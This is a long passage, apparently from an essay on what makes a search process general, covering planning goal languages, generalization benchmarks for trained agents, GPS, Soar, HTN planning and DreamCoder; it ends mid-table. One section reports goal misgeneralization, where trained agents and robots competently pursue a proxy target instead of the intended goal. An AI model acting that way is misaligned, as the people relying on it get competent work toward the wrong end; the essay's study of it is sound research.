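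De Giacomo and colleagues automated this rewriting for every goal in the backward-looking notation. Whether such a goal holds depends only on the current state and on which parts of the formula held one step earlier, so a few extra facts can record the relevant past. The rewritten problem is only moderately larger, and Fast Downward can solve it like any other.

"Exactly one room clean" is even simpler to compile. The compilation adds a fact called "finished" and two actions that make it true, one available when only the left room is clean and the other when only the right room is. The goal is now a single fact, and the plan is one step longer. The same method works for any set of states, although a set with no pattern needs an enormous number of actions.

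Compilation, which rewrites goals into a form the planner accepts, is a problem for the proposal that generality is the range of goals that can be stated. By that measure, compilation makes the planner more general without changing it. If we ignore the work of translation, the different levels of goal language become equivalent.

Nebel (2011), in *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms*, restores some of the differences by restricting the translation. The translator must work on the facts and actions without access to the particular start and goal, because otherwise it could do all the solving itself, like the two-colouring translator. Its output may be only moderately longer than its input, but its running time is unlimited. Nebel then asks how much longer the translation makes the plans.

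Some language features are only a convenience. If an action requires that a door is not locked, but the language has no "not", one can add a second fact, "door unlocked", and have every action that changes one fact change the other too. Plans stay the same length. Conditional effects, however, occur only in some circumstances, as when pressing a switch turns on the light only if the power is connected. Nebel proved that no translation can remove them if plans may grow only by a constant factor. If plans may grow more, a translation can break each action into steps that test the conditions one by one and then copy the results into the state. In one of Nebel's constructions, a plan grows by a factor of up to 3 + 2m, where m is the largest number of conditional effects in any action. With ten conditional effects, a 20-step plan could grow to 460 steps. Nebel doubted that this was of much practical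 use, since planners at the time could handle far fewer than 100 steps.

On this view, a language's expressive power is how concisely it can state problems and their plans. This is a better measure than the number of goals, but it is no longer a property of the search alone, because it depends on what someone is willing to add to the problem. A user or a program can add a fact to a planner's text file more easily than anyone can add one to the state inside a trained network.

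### Natural language

English seems to rank highest among languages for stating goals, however they are ranked by what they can express. People can use it to describe final states, histories, probabilities and preferences, and goals involving things no one listed as facts beforehand. Language models accept all of these as input.

A goal stated in English doesn't determine exactly which histories satisfy it. For example, "Visit A, then B, never C" leaves unclear whether the robot may pass through B before it reaches A, and whether the ban on C ends when the robot reaches B or lasts forever.

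| Rooms visited | B allowed before A, ban ends at B | B allowed before A, ban lasts | B not allowed before A, ban ends at B | B not allowed before A, ban lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | Achieved | Achieved | Achieved | Achieved |
| B, A, B | Achieved | Achieved | Failed | Failed |
| A, B, C | Achieved | Failed | Achieved | Failed |

The reward machine, which stops at "done", corresponds to the first reading, and the LTL formula given earlier corresponds to the second. The same English sentence can state four different goals, so whoever interprets it has to choose one. This ambiguity also makes goals hard to count, because counting them requires knowing when two inputs state the same goal.

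One response is to translate English into something precise. *RM-VLM*, from November 2026, turns task descriptions in natural language into reward machines connected to what the agent sees. This fixes the meaning, but the translator must first choose a reading. Abel and colleagues note the further difficulty that English and rewards describe things at very different levels of abstraction. They quote an earlier paper by Littman and colleagues on the trouble with "putting a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall". A request to tidy the kitchen carefully implies some trade-off between working quickly and avoiding scuffed walls, but the person making it has probably never quantified that trade-off.

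This vagueness is also useful, because someone who writes a goal in English can rely on the reader to fill in what any sensible person would want, instead of having to anticipate every case as they would in LTL. But the range of goals that can be stated then depends as much on the reader's knowledge as on the language, so it can't be determined by inspecting the input format.

### Accepting a goal is not achieving it

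A search process can accept a wide range of goals without being able to achieve them. An extreme example is a program that reads any LTL formula and always replies "no plan found". Breadth-first search accepts any set of states as its goal, but it is impractical on most problems with twenty blocks. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) describes the same problem in agents that learn to satisfy LTL goals. The usual method turns the formula into a machine that tracks progress, much like a reward machine, and combines it with the environment. Some earlier algorithms of this kind provably find the best policy, but in practice they need far too much experience, and it is unclear how to choose the settings on which the proof depends.

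At the other extreme, the 72-row route table accepts only nine goals, one for each cell of its maze, and achieves all of them. A search can therefore be no more general than the range of goals that can be stated to it, and it may be much less general.

Counting the goals a search achieves, instead of those it accepts, would be an improvement only if some goals counted more than others. If all goals counted equally, patternless sets of states would make up most of the count. These are easy to achieve because each contains about half of all states, so the search would usually reach one by chance within a few steps. The goals people care about, such as restacking twenty blocks in a given order, are few and hard to reach by chance. A tester has to sample from goals like those, including some that the system's makers didn't anticipate, and record how many the search achieves with a fixed amount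 of computation.

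## Does the search succeed at goals it was never trained or built for?

A goal can be new to a system in several ways, and success at one kind of new goal is weak evidence that the system will succeed at the other kinds. For example, a household robot might learn its job from a list of practice goals.

| Kind of novelty | What the robot practised | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| New parameter of a familiar goal | Put the cup 10, 20 or 40 cm along the shelf | Put it 30 cm along |
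| New combination of familiar parts | Put the cup on the shelf; put the plate in the sink | Put the plate on the shelf |
| Longer combination | Up to two such tasks in a row | Five tasks in a row |
| New concept | Goals about cups, plates, shelves and sinks | Put the most fragile thing out of the cat's reach |

A planner handles the first three kinds like any other goal because it wasn't trained on particular goals. For the fourth, someone has to add facts about fragility and cats to its input file. A trained network can perform differently on each of the four. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) identifies unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts as the open challenge for agents that follow instructions.

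### Training with the goal as an input

A goal-conditioned agent is a network that receives an observation and a goal and outputs an action. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to train one. Each episode starts with a randomly drawn goal, the reward is 1 when the agent achieves that goal and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the network to maximize average reward over all the goals.

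At first the agent almost always fails, which leaves little to learn from. A common remedy is to relabel the failures. If the robot was told to put the cup on the shelf but put it on the table instead, the trainer records the episode as a successful attempt at "put the cup on the table". Every episode then teaches the agent how to reach some goal.

Neither step requires the agent to search. If the network has learned to move its arm 20 cm for one goal and 40 cm for another, it can reach the 30 cm mark by interpolating between the two movements, without comparing any alternatives. Interpolation fails when something makes the blended movement wrong, such as a vase at 25 cm. A search would test the movement against a model of the shelf and look for a way around the vase. Relabelling doesn't help much here because it only adds goals that the agent has reached by accident, and these won't include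 sorting five objects.

### New combinations and longer goals

The cleanest test of new combinations comes from Lin, Kumar and Tan (2025), in *Human-Like Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Synthetic Environments*. An agent in a simulated room had to walk to one of four groups of objects, following instructions such as "few yellow cubes" or "green capsule on red cube". One version held out 40 of 200 possible instructions from training, and the other held out 1,200 of 6,000. The held-out instructions were new combinations of words that had all occurred in training.

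Training stopped when an agent succeeded 80% of the time. The agents that reached this level succeeded on 76% to 79% of the held-out instructions, so the new combinations barely lowered their success rate. One agent never learned its training instructions, and it scored 25% on the held-out ones, which is chance. Lin and colleagues also joined the two kinds of phrase into longer instructions, with 160,000 possibilities. An agent reached 53% on these, but only after 100,000 more practice episodes.

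The agents received each instruction already divided into slots for quantity, colour, shape and so on, so they didn't have to work out its structure. The room had no obstacles, so once an agent had identified the target, it could easily reach it. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent can understand a new goal more than whether it can find a way to achieve it.

In *SpecRLBench*, Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) tested longer goals written in temporal logic. In one environment, an agent moves around a grid of letters. A goal might be to reach c or d while avoiding b, then f while avoiding e, then three more letters. The unseen goals were longer than the training goals or had a different logical structure. The table gives success rates on the letter grid for five methods. The last column is the square of the familiar-goal rate, for reasons explained below.

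| Method | How it handles the formula | Familiar goals | Unseen goals | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | Gives the network the whole remaining formula | 59% | 1% | 35% |
| RAD-embeddings | Gives it a code for a machine that tracks the formula | 91% | 79% | 83% |
| DeepLTL | Gives it a sequence of subgoals | 83% | 70% | 69% |
| GCRL-LTL | Chooses a sequence of subgoals with a hand-written heuristic | 76% | 66% | 58% |
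| GenZ-LTL | Gives it only the current subgoal | 98% | 94% | 96% |

Guo and colleagues attribute the declines to novelty, but length alone could explain many of them. For every method except LTL2Action, successful runs on the unseen goals took about twice as many steps as on familiar goals. If a goal twice as long is like two familiar goals in a row, an agent that achieves each with probability 0.83 achieves both with probability 0.69. Four of the five methods come close to this estimate or beat it, while LTL2Action falls far below it.

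The estimate is rough, and it fits less well elsewhere. With a simulated robot arm, RAD-embeddings fell from 96% to 75%, while squaring 96% gives an estimate of 92%. In general, performance fell most on new goals for the two methods that give the network an encoding of the entire goal. GenZ-LTL's network never receives a new kind of goal, because the rest of the system gives it one familiar subgoal at a time. GenZ-LTL's success at new goals is therefore largely due to the code that keeps track of the formula.

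None of these tests involved new concepts. Guo and colleagues leave goals with propositions absent from training to future work.

Carta and colleagues built HERAKLES, which has a similar division of labour, except that a language model chooses the subgoals from those a small network has already mastered. They compared it with three other systems in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. In BOSS, a language model chains together skills learned from demonstrations. FuN represents subgoals as points in a learned numerical space. POAD is a language model that chooses each elementary action itself.

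| Goal | HERAKLES | BOSS | FuN | POAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood (trained) | 92% | 88% | 73% | 80% |
| Collect 2 woods | 92% | 72% | 35% | 41% |
| Collect 4 woods | 91% | 55% | 8% | 7% |
| Make wood pickaxe (trained) | 47% | 37% | 11% | 75% |
| Create wood pickaxe | 44% | 39% | 16% | 71% |
| Make wood sword | 40% | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Rewording a trained goal hardly affects any of the systems, but it doesn't test them on a new one. HERAKLES does almost as well with repetition, the simplest kind of longer combination. Making a sword is a new goal that needs the same preparation as making a pickaxe but a different final action. POAD was by far the best at making pickaxes but never made a sword, so a high score on trained goals doesn't predict success on a similar new one. HERAKLES's results varied a lot between its five training runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points on the sword,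 so the gap between 47% and 40% means little.

### Agents built on language models

Language models are trained on text about far more concepts than any of these agents practised, but they can still fail at long combinations of those concepts. *Learning Simple Test-Time Environments* tested two small models on web pages assembled from familiar parts, such as forms and buttons.

*Learning Simple Test-Time Environments for LLM Web Agents* (2026) reports that success fell from 85% to 19% for Qwen3-8B and from 97% to 46% for GPT-4o-mini as the number of parts rose from three to eight. If each part carried its own fixed risk of error, the rates at eight parts would be about 65% and 92%, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Handling all the parts together is harder than handling each one separately.

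Training in one environment also carries over poorly to others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models by reinforcement learning in one of five environments, including a web shop, a household simulator and a crafting game, then tested them in all five. Models with 7 billion parameters gained 15 to 65 percentage points in the environment they trained in. In the other four, the average change ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 7. Training carried over much better to harder goals in the same environment. After training only on easy shopping tasks, a model's success on hard ones rose from 17% to 78%.

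Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, found an even sharper drop in performance outside the training domains. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 40,000 planning examples from ten domains. It produced valid plans for 83% of new problems in those domains but for none of 500 problems in two other domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on planning problems with random names suggest that much larger models don't fail this way, although Google may have trained it on those domains.

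### Capable behaviour with the wrong target

An agent that fails at a new goal may lack the ability to achieve it, or it may be competently pursuing something else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues were the first to demonstrate the second kind of failure experimentally, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles and enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

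In another game, an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was useful. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the ratio, the agent still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it now needed only half the keys.

In both games, the training levels didn't distinguish the intended goal from a simpler substitute. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but a designer has to know which feature to vary. The coin game already generated a different level each time, and that variety didn't help while the coin stayed at the end of the level.

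These agents had no separate goal input, only a coin or chest somewhere in the picture. Robots that follow written instructions are a more direct test. Vision-language-action models take camera images and an instruction and output movements, and many succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, note that LIBERO's test tasks repeat the training tasks with slightly different starting positions, so a model may be able to succeed by interpolating. When they replaced the instruction "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", the robot picked up the salad dressing anyway. When they removed the bottle, the robot grasped at the air where the bottle usually stood.

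*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) attributes this to the training data, in which the scene almost determines the instruction, so a network can do well in training without using the instruction. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) supports this explanation. When told only to "do something", a model called π0 still completed 43% of the tasks in a group where the scene reveals the task, but only 2% in a group where the same scene is used for many goals.

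*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six such models by asking for a different object in a familiar scene, a new combination of familiar parts. Success rates fell from 86–98% on the original tasks to 6–30%. Three of the models carried out the scene's old task. The other three responded to the instruction, but usually by going to where the requested object had stood in training, as if the instruction selected a remembered location.

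In one of these models, π0.5, Zhang and colleagues separated two routes by which the instruction affects movement. One passes through the image and helps find the object, and the other goes straight from the instruction to the action. After the object had moved, the unmodified robot reached it in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the robot reached the object in 199 of 200 attempts even with the direct route blocked. The network therefore had a way of locating the object, but a remembered location often overrode it, and testing only on the familiar tasks couldn't have shown this.

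Strengthening the first route and suppressing the second, without retraining, raised success on one group of moved-object tasks from 17% to 41%. So the robot had the skills to achieve some of the goals it had been failing at. Under the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a system misgeneralizes its goal only if it is capable of achieving the intended one. Failing at a new goal is therefore weak evidence that a system can't search for ways to achieve it.

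*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a separate, biased model of what is rewarding. Improving the model of the environment makes the agent's plans more competent but doesn't correct the bias, so the agent also gets better at planning for the wrong goal.

Robots controlled by reasoning models seem to follow new instructions better. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used trial and error on LIBERO to train a 27-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before each movement. The model succeeded in 74% of the original tasks, well below π0.5's 97%, but it also succeeded in 57% of new tasks in familiar scenes. It completed 39% of LIBERO's long tasks before training on any of them, while the same model without robot training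 completed 0.4%.

Tang and colleagues cite a success rate of 0.75% for π0.5 on the new tasks, while Zhang and colleagues measured 30%. The lower figure averages four groups of tasks and the higher one three, but this can't explain the gap, since even a zero on the fourth group would leave an average of 22%. The reasoning model did much better than either figure. However, the two systems also differ in size, training method and the kind of movement command they produce, so the comparison doesn't establish that reasoning caused the better results.

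Robot agents that use the largest models still struggle with tasks that combine several others. *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026) let such agents refine a shared set of skills and then tested them on tasks left out of that process. Success rose by 14 to 32 points on one benchmark. On the combined tasks, GPT-6 Astra improved from 30% to 44%, while Gemini fell from 24% to 21%.

### New relative to what?

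On LIBERO's original tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 81% at its highest effort setting, more than the model that Tang and colleagues had trained on those tasks. This would be strong evidence of success at new goals if GPT-6 Astra's training data included nothing similar, but outsiders can't inspect that data. The same objection applies to almost every result from a large language model, because whether a goal is new depends on what the system was trained on.

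Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* that the worry is realistic. They searched the public training data of Olmo 3, a language model, for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from programming competitions. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

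Holding back half of a benchmark isn't a sufficient precaution either. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in a reasoning test, and accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Accuracy stayed flat on a related test, though Olmo 3 scored near chance there from the start. The improvement carried over to new items, but apparently only to items of the same type.

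One reply is to generate goals at random. The exact goal is then unlikely to occur in the training data, but the test covers only the features that the generator varies, as the game with the coin showed. Another is to invent goals after the model's training has finished. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in 2026, consists of small games whose rules players must discover. Some agents now score near the maximum on its 25 public games, but *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) cautions that the models these agents use were released after the games and may have been trained on material about the games.

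One way to test whether a model has memorized the public games is to write new ones. For *Continual-ARC* (2026), AI agents wrote games designed to differ from the public ones. GLM-5.3 Flash solved 43% of the new levels and 40% of the public ones, so it shows no sign of having memorized the public games. However, the selection of the new games involved another model, Kimi, for which they were about as hard as the public ones. If both models had benefited equally from seeing the public games, the selection could have favoured easier new games and hidden that benefit.

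A third reply is to keep the test private. In a 2025 competition before ARC-AGI-3's launch, entrants could see three games and were scored on three hidden ones. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner scored 12.58% by learning which actions changed the screen and trying as many of them as possible. Keeping the games private ensures that a model hasn't seen them, but the model may still have learned the ideas they use. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) used 20 families of unpublished games, and notes that they still rely on ideas the models have already learned, such as finding paths and matching.

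The objection does not apply to small agents like those of Lin and colleagues, because the experimenters generated everything the agents trained on and can list exactly what is new to them. For large models, the closest substitute may be a goal that nobody had achieved before, such as solving the open mathematics problems that OpenAI's model solved, though the training data may still have contained most of the techniques.

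## Does breaking problems into subproblems make a search general?

In the tests of long new goals, a separate program split each goal into familiar subgoals, which the best agent received one at a time. A search that could split any problem by itself would arguably be general.

Splitting a problem can greatly reduce the work of searching. Suppose a solution is ten steps long and there are three choices at each step, which makes 3^10 = 59,049 possible paths. Given a state halfway along the solution, the search can look for two five-step paths instead, with only 2 × 3^5 = 486 possibilities to check.

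The saving depends on knowing the halfway state. With 20 candidates for it, the search might have to examine 20 × 486 = 9,720 paths, which is still far fewer than without subgoals. If the search has no candidates and tries every state it can reach in five steps, there can be 243 such states, each with 243 continuations, which brings the total back to 59,049. How much a method saves therefore depends on where it gets its subgoals.

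### Means-ends analysis

The General Problem Solver (GPS), Newell and Simon's program from 1957, got its subgoals by comparing what it had with what it wanted. This method, known as means-ends analysis, works as follows:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick out a difference. If there is none, stop.
2. Choose an operator, meaning an action, that reduces this kind of difference.
3. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it and return to step 1. If they don't, make them a subgoal and run the whole procedure on that first.

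Newell and Simon illustrated it with a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school but whose car won't start.

| Goal | Difference | Operator | Precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child at school | Distance | Drive there | The car works |
| The car works | Dead battery | Repair shop fits a new one | The shop knows about the problem |
| The shop knows about the problem | No communication | Telephone | None outstanding |

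Each precondition becomes the goal in the next row. The parent then works back up the table by phoning the shop, getting the battery and driving to the school.

Nothing in the three steps is specific to cars. To choose an operator, however, GPS used a table of which operators reduce which differences. Users had to write this table for each domain, along with a list of the differences ranked by importance.

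| Domain | Difference | Operators that reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Getting around | Distance | Drive, walk, take a bus |
| Logic | Right parts, wrong order | Rules that swap two parts |
| Logic | Wrong connective, such as "implies" for "or" | Rules that rewrite one connective as another |

With the logic entries, GPS could turn "R and (not-P implies Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". The two halves were in the wrong order, so it swapped them. The bracket contained "implies" where the goal had "or", so it rewrote this part as "P or Q". Finally, it swapped P and Q. GPS's procedure was general, but it relied on domain-specific entries for guidance, and the logic entries would be useless for getting a child to school.

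Later planners did not need the handwritten table, because they could look up in their action descriptions which actions would make a missing fact true.

Ranking the differences is harder to automate, and the ranking can contain most of the solution. In Towers of Hanoi, suppose the user ranks the largest disc as most important. To move that disc to the target peg, GPS must first achieve the subgoal of getting all the smaller discs onto the spare peg. Applying the same reasoning to the largest of the smaller discs, and so on, produces the standard solution. If the user ranks the smallest disc as most important instead, GPS starts by putting it on the target peg, where it blocks all the others.

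### Subgoals for every difficulty

GPS's subgoals were about the problem it was working on. Soar, a successor that Newell helped to design, also creates subgoals about its own decisions. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) describe Soar as a program that treats every task as a search through a space of states. At each step, rules propose operators and add preferences, which can reject an operator or rank one above another. A fixed procedure combines the preferences to select an operator. If the preferences don't determine a choice, Soar reaches an impasse and automatically creates a subgoal to resolve it.

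Laird and colleagues call this ability to set up a subgoal for any problematic decision universal subgoaling. It covers several kinds of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Subgoal |
|---|---|
| Several moves are possible and no rule prefers one | Choose between them |
| No rule can carry out the chosen operation directly | Carry it out in smaller steps |
| The value of a position isn't obvious | Evaluate the position |
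| The chosen move isn't legal yet | Make it legal |

The subgoal in the bottom row is the kind that means-ends analysis produces. The eight puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3 × 3 board with one gap, illustrates the top row. If three tiles could move into the gap and no rule favours any of them, Soar tries the moves on an internal copy of the board and evaluates the results. If it can't evaluate a result, it sets up a further subgoal. As soon as it has a preference that settles the choice, it stops comparing and makes the move.

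Soar then stores the result as a new rule, a process called chunking. It traces back through its reasoning to find which features of the original situation it used, and makes these the conditions of the rule. When those features occur again, the rule applies immediately, so there is no impasse. The stored rules can also help with related tasks.

In 1987, Soar sometimes learned overly general rules and couldn't recover from them. Laird (2022) reports in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that a redesigned version guarantees that each rule is correct relative to the reasoning behind it. Soar still doesn't store results that depend on numerical estimates of an operator's value, because the same decision might come out differently next time.

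johnswentworth describes storing solutions to common subproblems as a general trick that speeds up a search but mostly doesn't steer it. Soar is a partial counterexample, because many of its stored results are preferences between moves, and those steer every later search to which they apply. Lucius Bushnaq, commenting on the post, also thought stored solutions should count as heuristics. Both storage and relaxation, he argued, replace a hard problem with a related one that is easier to solve, and in the case of storage it is easier because the answer is already known.

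By 1987 researchers had applied Soar to more than a dozen toy problems, including Towers of Hanoi, and to parts of several expert systems. One was R1, an industrial program that configured computers, and Soar reproduced about a quarter of what R1 could do. The architecture was the same for all these tasks, but people wrote the states and operators for each one. Among other limitations, Laird and colleagues noted that Soar could not acquire new tasks or create new representations.

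The programmers' choice of representation also affected how widely the learned rules applied. In the eight puzzle, the state described each tile's position separately, so a rule could depend on one tile's position and ignore the rest. If the state were an indivisible symbol, each rule would apply to only one arrangement of the board.

Universal subgoaling creates a subgoal for every impasse but doesn't supply the knowledge needed to achieve it. In one of Laird's examples, a cleaning robot decides to fetch an object and has no rule for doing this directly. Soar sets up the subgoal automatically, but the robot then needs rules that respond to the impasse by proposing to find the object, go to it and pick it up. These rules have to come from a programmer or from earlier learning.

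### Does recursion make a search retargetable?

A process is recursive if it calls itself on smaller problems. johnswentworth argues that recursion favours retargetable search even in a system that only ever has one final goal. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a path-finder can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. If it solves these smaller problems by calling itself, it has to accept the destination as an input, so it can't be permanently fixed on Seattle.

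johnswentworth also expects training to favour compact solutions, and one routine that takes its goal as an input is shorter than a separate routine for every subgoal. Ivan Vendrov, another commenter, agreed that recursion strengthens the case for such a search, but only in recurrent networks, which feed their results back into themselves. The transformers behind language models don't do this within a single step, though a model that writes out its reasoning does take that text back in as input.

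Towers of Hanoi is a good test of the argument, because its standard program is recursive:

```
move(n, from, to, spare):
    if n = 0: stop
    move(n - 1, from, spare, to)
    move disc n from "from" to "to"
    move(n - 1, spare, to, from)
```

Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n discs means solving it twice with n − 1 discs and making one extra move. One disc therefore takes 1 move, two take 3, three take 7, and n take 2^n − 1.

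The program takes its goal as an input, as we would expect from johnswentworth's argument, but it only accepts goals of the form "move the n smallest discs from this peg to that one". With three discs stacked on the left peg, a user can ask it to move the top one, two or three discs to either of the other pegs. That makes 6 goals, but the rules of the puzzle allow 26 arrangements besides the starting one. With 20 discs, the program calls itself over a million times, but with only 57 different goals. It can't accept most of the roughly 3.5 billion arrangements of 20 discs as goals, or any goal about something other than the discs.

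The Hanoi program never compares alternatives, so one could say it isn't a search, but the same limit applies to recursive programs that do search. Suppose a railway route-finder plans long journeys by searching for a route to an intermediate station and then searching again from there. It calls itself with many different stations, so it must accept any of them as a destination. It need not accept other kinds of goals, such as spending less than £50 or arriving with a clean coat.

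Recursion implies only that a search can be retargeted to the subgoals that actually arise, which might differ in kind from the final goal. For example, a robot built to "visit A, then B, and never enter C" could split this goal into "reach A without entering C" and "reach B without entering C". The search that handles both parts has to accept different rooms as destinations, but it doesn't have to accept other conditions on the robot's whole history.

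This matters for Wentworth's proposal to align a system by redirecting the search inside it. In his exchange with Rohin Shah, he explained that engineers would change only the outermost call, which holds the final goal, and let the search call itself on whatever subgoals the new goal requires. That works only if the engineers can express the new goal in a form the search accepts.

The argument is strongest when the subgoals vary widely. johnswentworth's example of a general problem-solver is a colleague whose jobs included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Such jobs involve subgoals about money, dates, places and other people's consent. A single search that handles all of these accepts a wide range of goals. It might also accept goals that the jobs don't require, since the code for a path-finder that takes any destination can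 be as short as the code for one that takes ten particular destinations. The Hanoi program doesn't gain this extra generality, because its short code relies on the regular pattern of its subgoals.

### When subgoals interfere

Splitting a problem works best when the parts are independent. The standard example of dependent parts is the Sussman anomaly, which Gerald Sussman studied in the 1970s. It has three blocks, A, B and C, and the goal has two parts, A on B and B on C.

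```
Start        Goal

              A
C             B
A   B         C
```

A planner that works on one part at a time gets into trouble whichever part it chooses first.

| Part it achieves first | Moves | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A on B | C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 5 |
| B on C | B onto C, B to table, C to table, A onto B, A to table, B onto C, A onto B | 7 |
| Neither separately | C to table, B onto C, A onto B | 3 |

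If the planner puts A on B first, it has to take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, it buries A under B and C. A planner that never undoes a part it has achieved can't solve the problem. The shortest plan switches between the parts. It moves C to prepare for putting A on B, then puts B on C, and finally puts A on B.

Adding one more subgoal removes the difficulty. If the planner achieves "C on the table", then "B on C", then "A on B", it never has to undo anything. But "C on the table" isn't in the original goal, so a planner that only splits up the goal it receives won't find it. It has to infer that towers must be built from the bottom up.

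In some problems, reaching all the obvious subgoals requires undoing some of them along the way, whatever the order. Someone who solves the eight puzzle one tile at a time eventually has to move tiles already in place to get the next one in. In the 1980s Richard Korf dealt with this by storing macro-operators, fixed sequences of moves that put one more tile in place and return the earlier ones to their places by the end. Each tile then becomes a separate subproblem again. Soar can learn macro-operators through chunking.

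Other problems can't be split into useful parts. A password of ten lower-case letters has 26^10, or about 140 trillion, possibilities. If the login page checked each half separately, an attacker would need at most 2 × 26^5, or about 24 million, guesses. A real login page shows only whether the whole password is right, so the attacker can't tell when the first half is correct. johnswentworth wrote, in reply to Leon Lang's comment on his post, that guessing is fine for small subproblems and that most of the work is in reducing a big problem to them. No search, however general, can do that reduction for a password.

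### Decompositions written by hand

In hierarchical task network (HTN) planning, people write down the subgoals, so the planner doesn't have to find them. The planner starts with a task, such as a journey, and a set of methods for breaking tasks into subtasks.

| Task | Method | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel from X to Y | Taxi, within one city | Call a taxi, ride to Y, pay |
| Travel from X to Y | Plane, between cities | Buy a ticket, travel from X to the airport, fly, travel from the other airport to Y |

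The planner keeps replacing tasks with subtasks until only basic actions remain. The plane method contains two shorter journeys, so the planner uses its travel methods again for those. It never considers plans in which the traveler pays for the taxi before calling it. But if no method includes trains, the planner can't produce a plan that uses one, even if the domain includes an action for boarding a train.

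Soar also splits tasks into a hierarchy, but Laird points out that it doesn't fix the hierarchy in advance. The hierarchy depends on which rules apply at the time, and Soar can plan, search its memory or interact with its surroundings before deciding how to proceed.

*Complexity Results for HTN Planning* (Erol, Hendler and Nau, 1994) proved that even though people write the methods, it is undecidable whether a task has a plan in HTN planning without restrictions. The proof uses methods as grammar rules, which expand a symbol into longer and longer strings. One task can expand into any string from one grammar, and another task into any string from a second grammar. The planner can interleave the steps of the two tasks, and preconditions can force each letter from one to match a letter from the other. A plan then exists exactly when the grammars have a string in common, which no algorithm can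 decide for every pair of grammars.

Restricting the methods makes the problem decidable. The table covers descriptions that use a fixed list of facts, as in the earlier comparison of planning languages.

| Restriction on the methods | Deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Subtasks strictly in order, with no interleaving | Takes at most exponential time |
| At most one subtask that needs further splitting, always last | PSPACE-complete, like classical planning |

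Hierarchical task networks can describe problems that classical planning can't, but the planner can split tasks only in the ways somebody gave it. Being able to express more decompositions doesn't make it better at finding them.

### Learning the parts

A system can also extract reusable parts from problems it has already solved. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns to write short programs from examples of what they should do. It repeats three steps:

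- It searches for programs that solve the tasks it has been set.
- It looks for pieces that many of these programs share and adds the most useful ones to a library as new instructions.
- It trains a network to predict which instructions a task is likely to need, using both real tasks and tasks it makes up.

Later programs can call the new instructions by name, as Solomonoff proposed for stored solutions, which makes those programs shorter and easier to find. But each new instruction adds a choice at every step. If the library grows from 20 instructions to 25 and the new ones don't help with a task that takes 12 instructions, there are about 15 times as many sequences to search. A library is therefore useful only if future problems resemble past ones. DreamCoder limits the size of its library by adding a routine only if it shortens the programs by more than it lengthens the library.

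Stitch, from 2023, finds the shared pieces thousands of times faster. LILO, from the same year, combines Stitch with a language model that helps write the programs and gives the library routines readable names and descriptions.

DreamCoder finds its own parts, which neither GPS nor an HTN planner could do. Ellis and colleagues ran it in eight domains, including list processing, drawing and building towers of blocks. Its method of building libraries is general, but it learned a separate library suited to each domain. The robot agents that refined a shared set of skills had a similar limitation, since the refined skills helped less reliably with tasks that combined several other tasks.

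### A million steps without an error

One of the longest decompositions run with a language model also uses Towers of Hanoi. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, set out to solve the 20-disc puzzle, which takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, reasoning models that had to list all the moves themselves usually managed five or six discs and almost always failed beyond that.

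Meyerson and colleagues sent a separate request to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model, for every move. Each request gave the current disc positions and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting positions. The system sent the same request several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded any response that was too long or had the wrong format, since such responses often contained faulty reasoning.

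If each response is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong ones agree, an answer that wins by k votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The model's error rate was around one in a thousand for normal-length responses. The table shows what the formula gives for p = 0.999 if errors are independent.

| Lead required | Chance of a wrong move | Chance that all 1,048,575 moves are right |
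|---|---|---|
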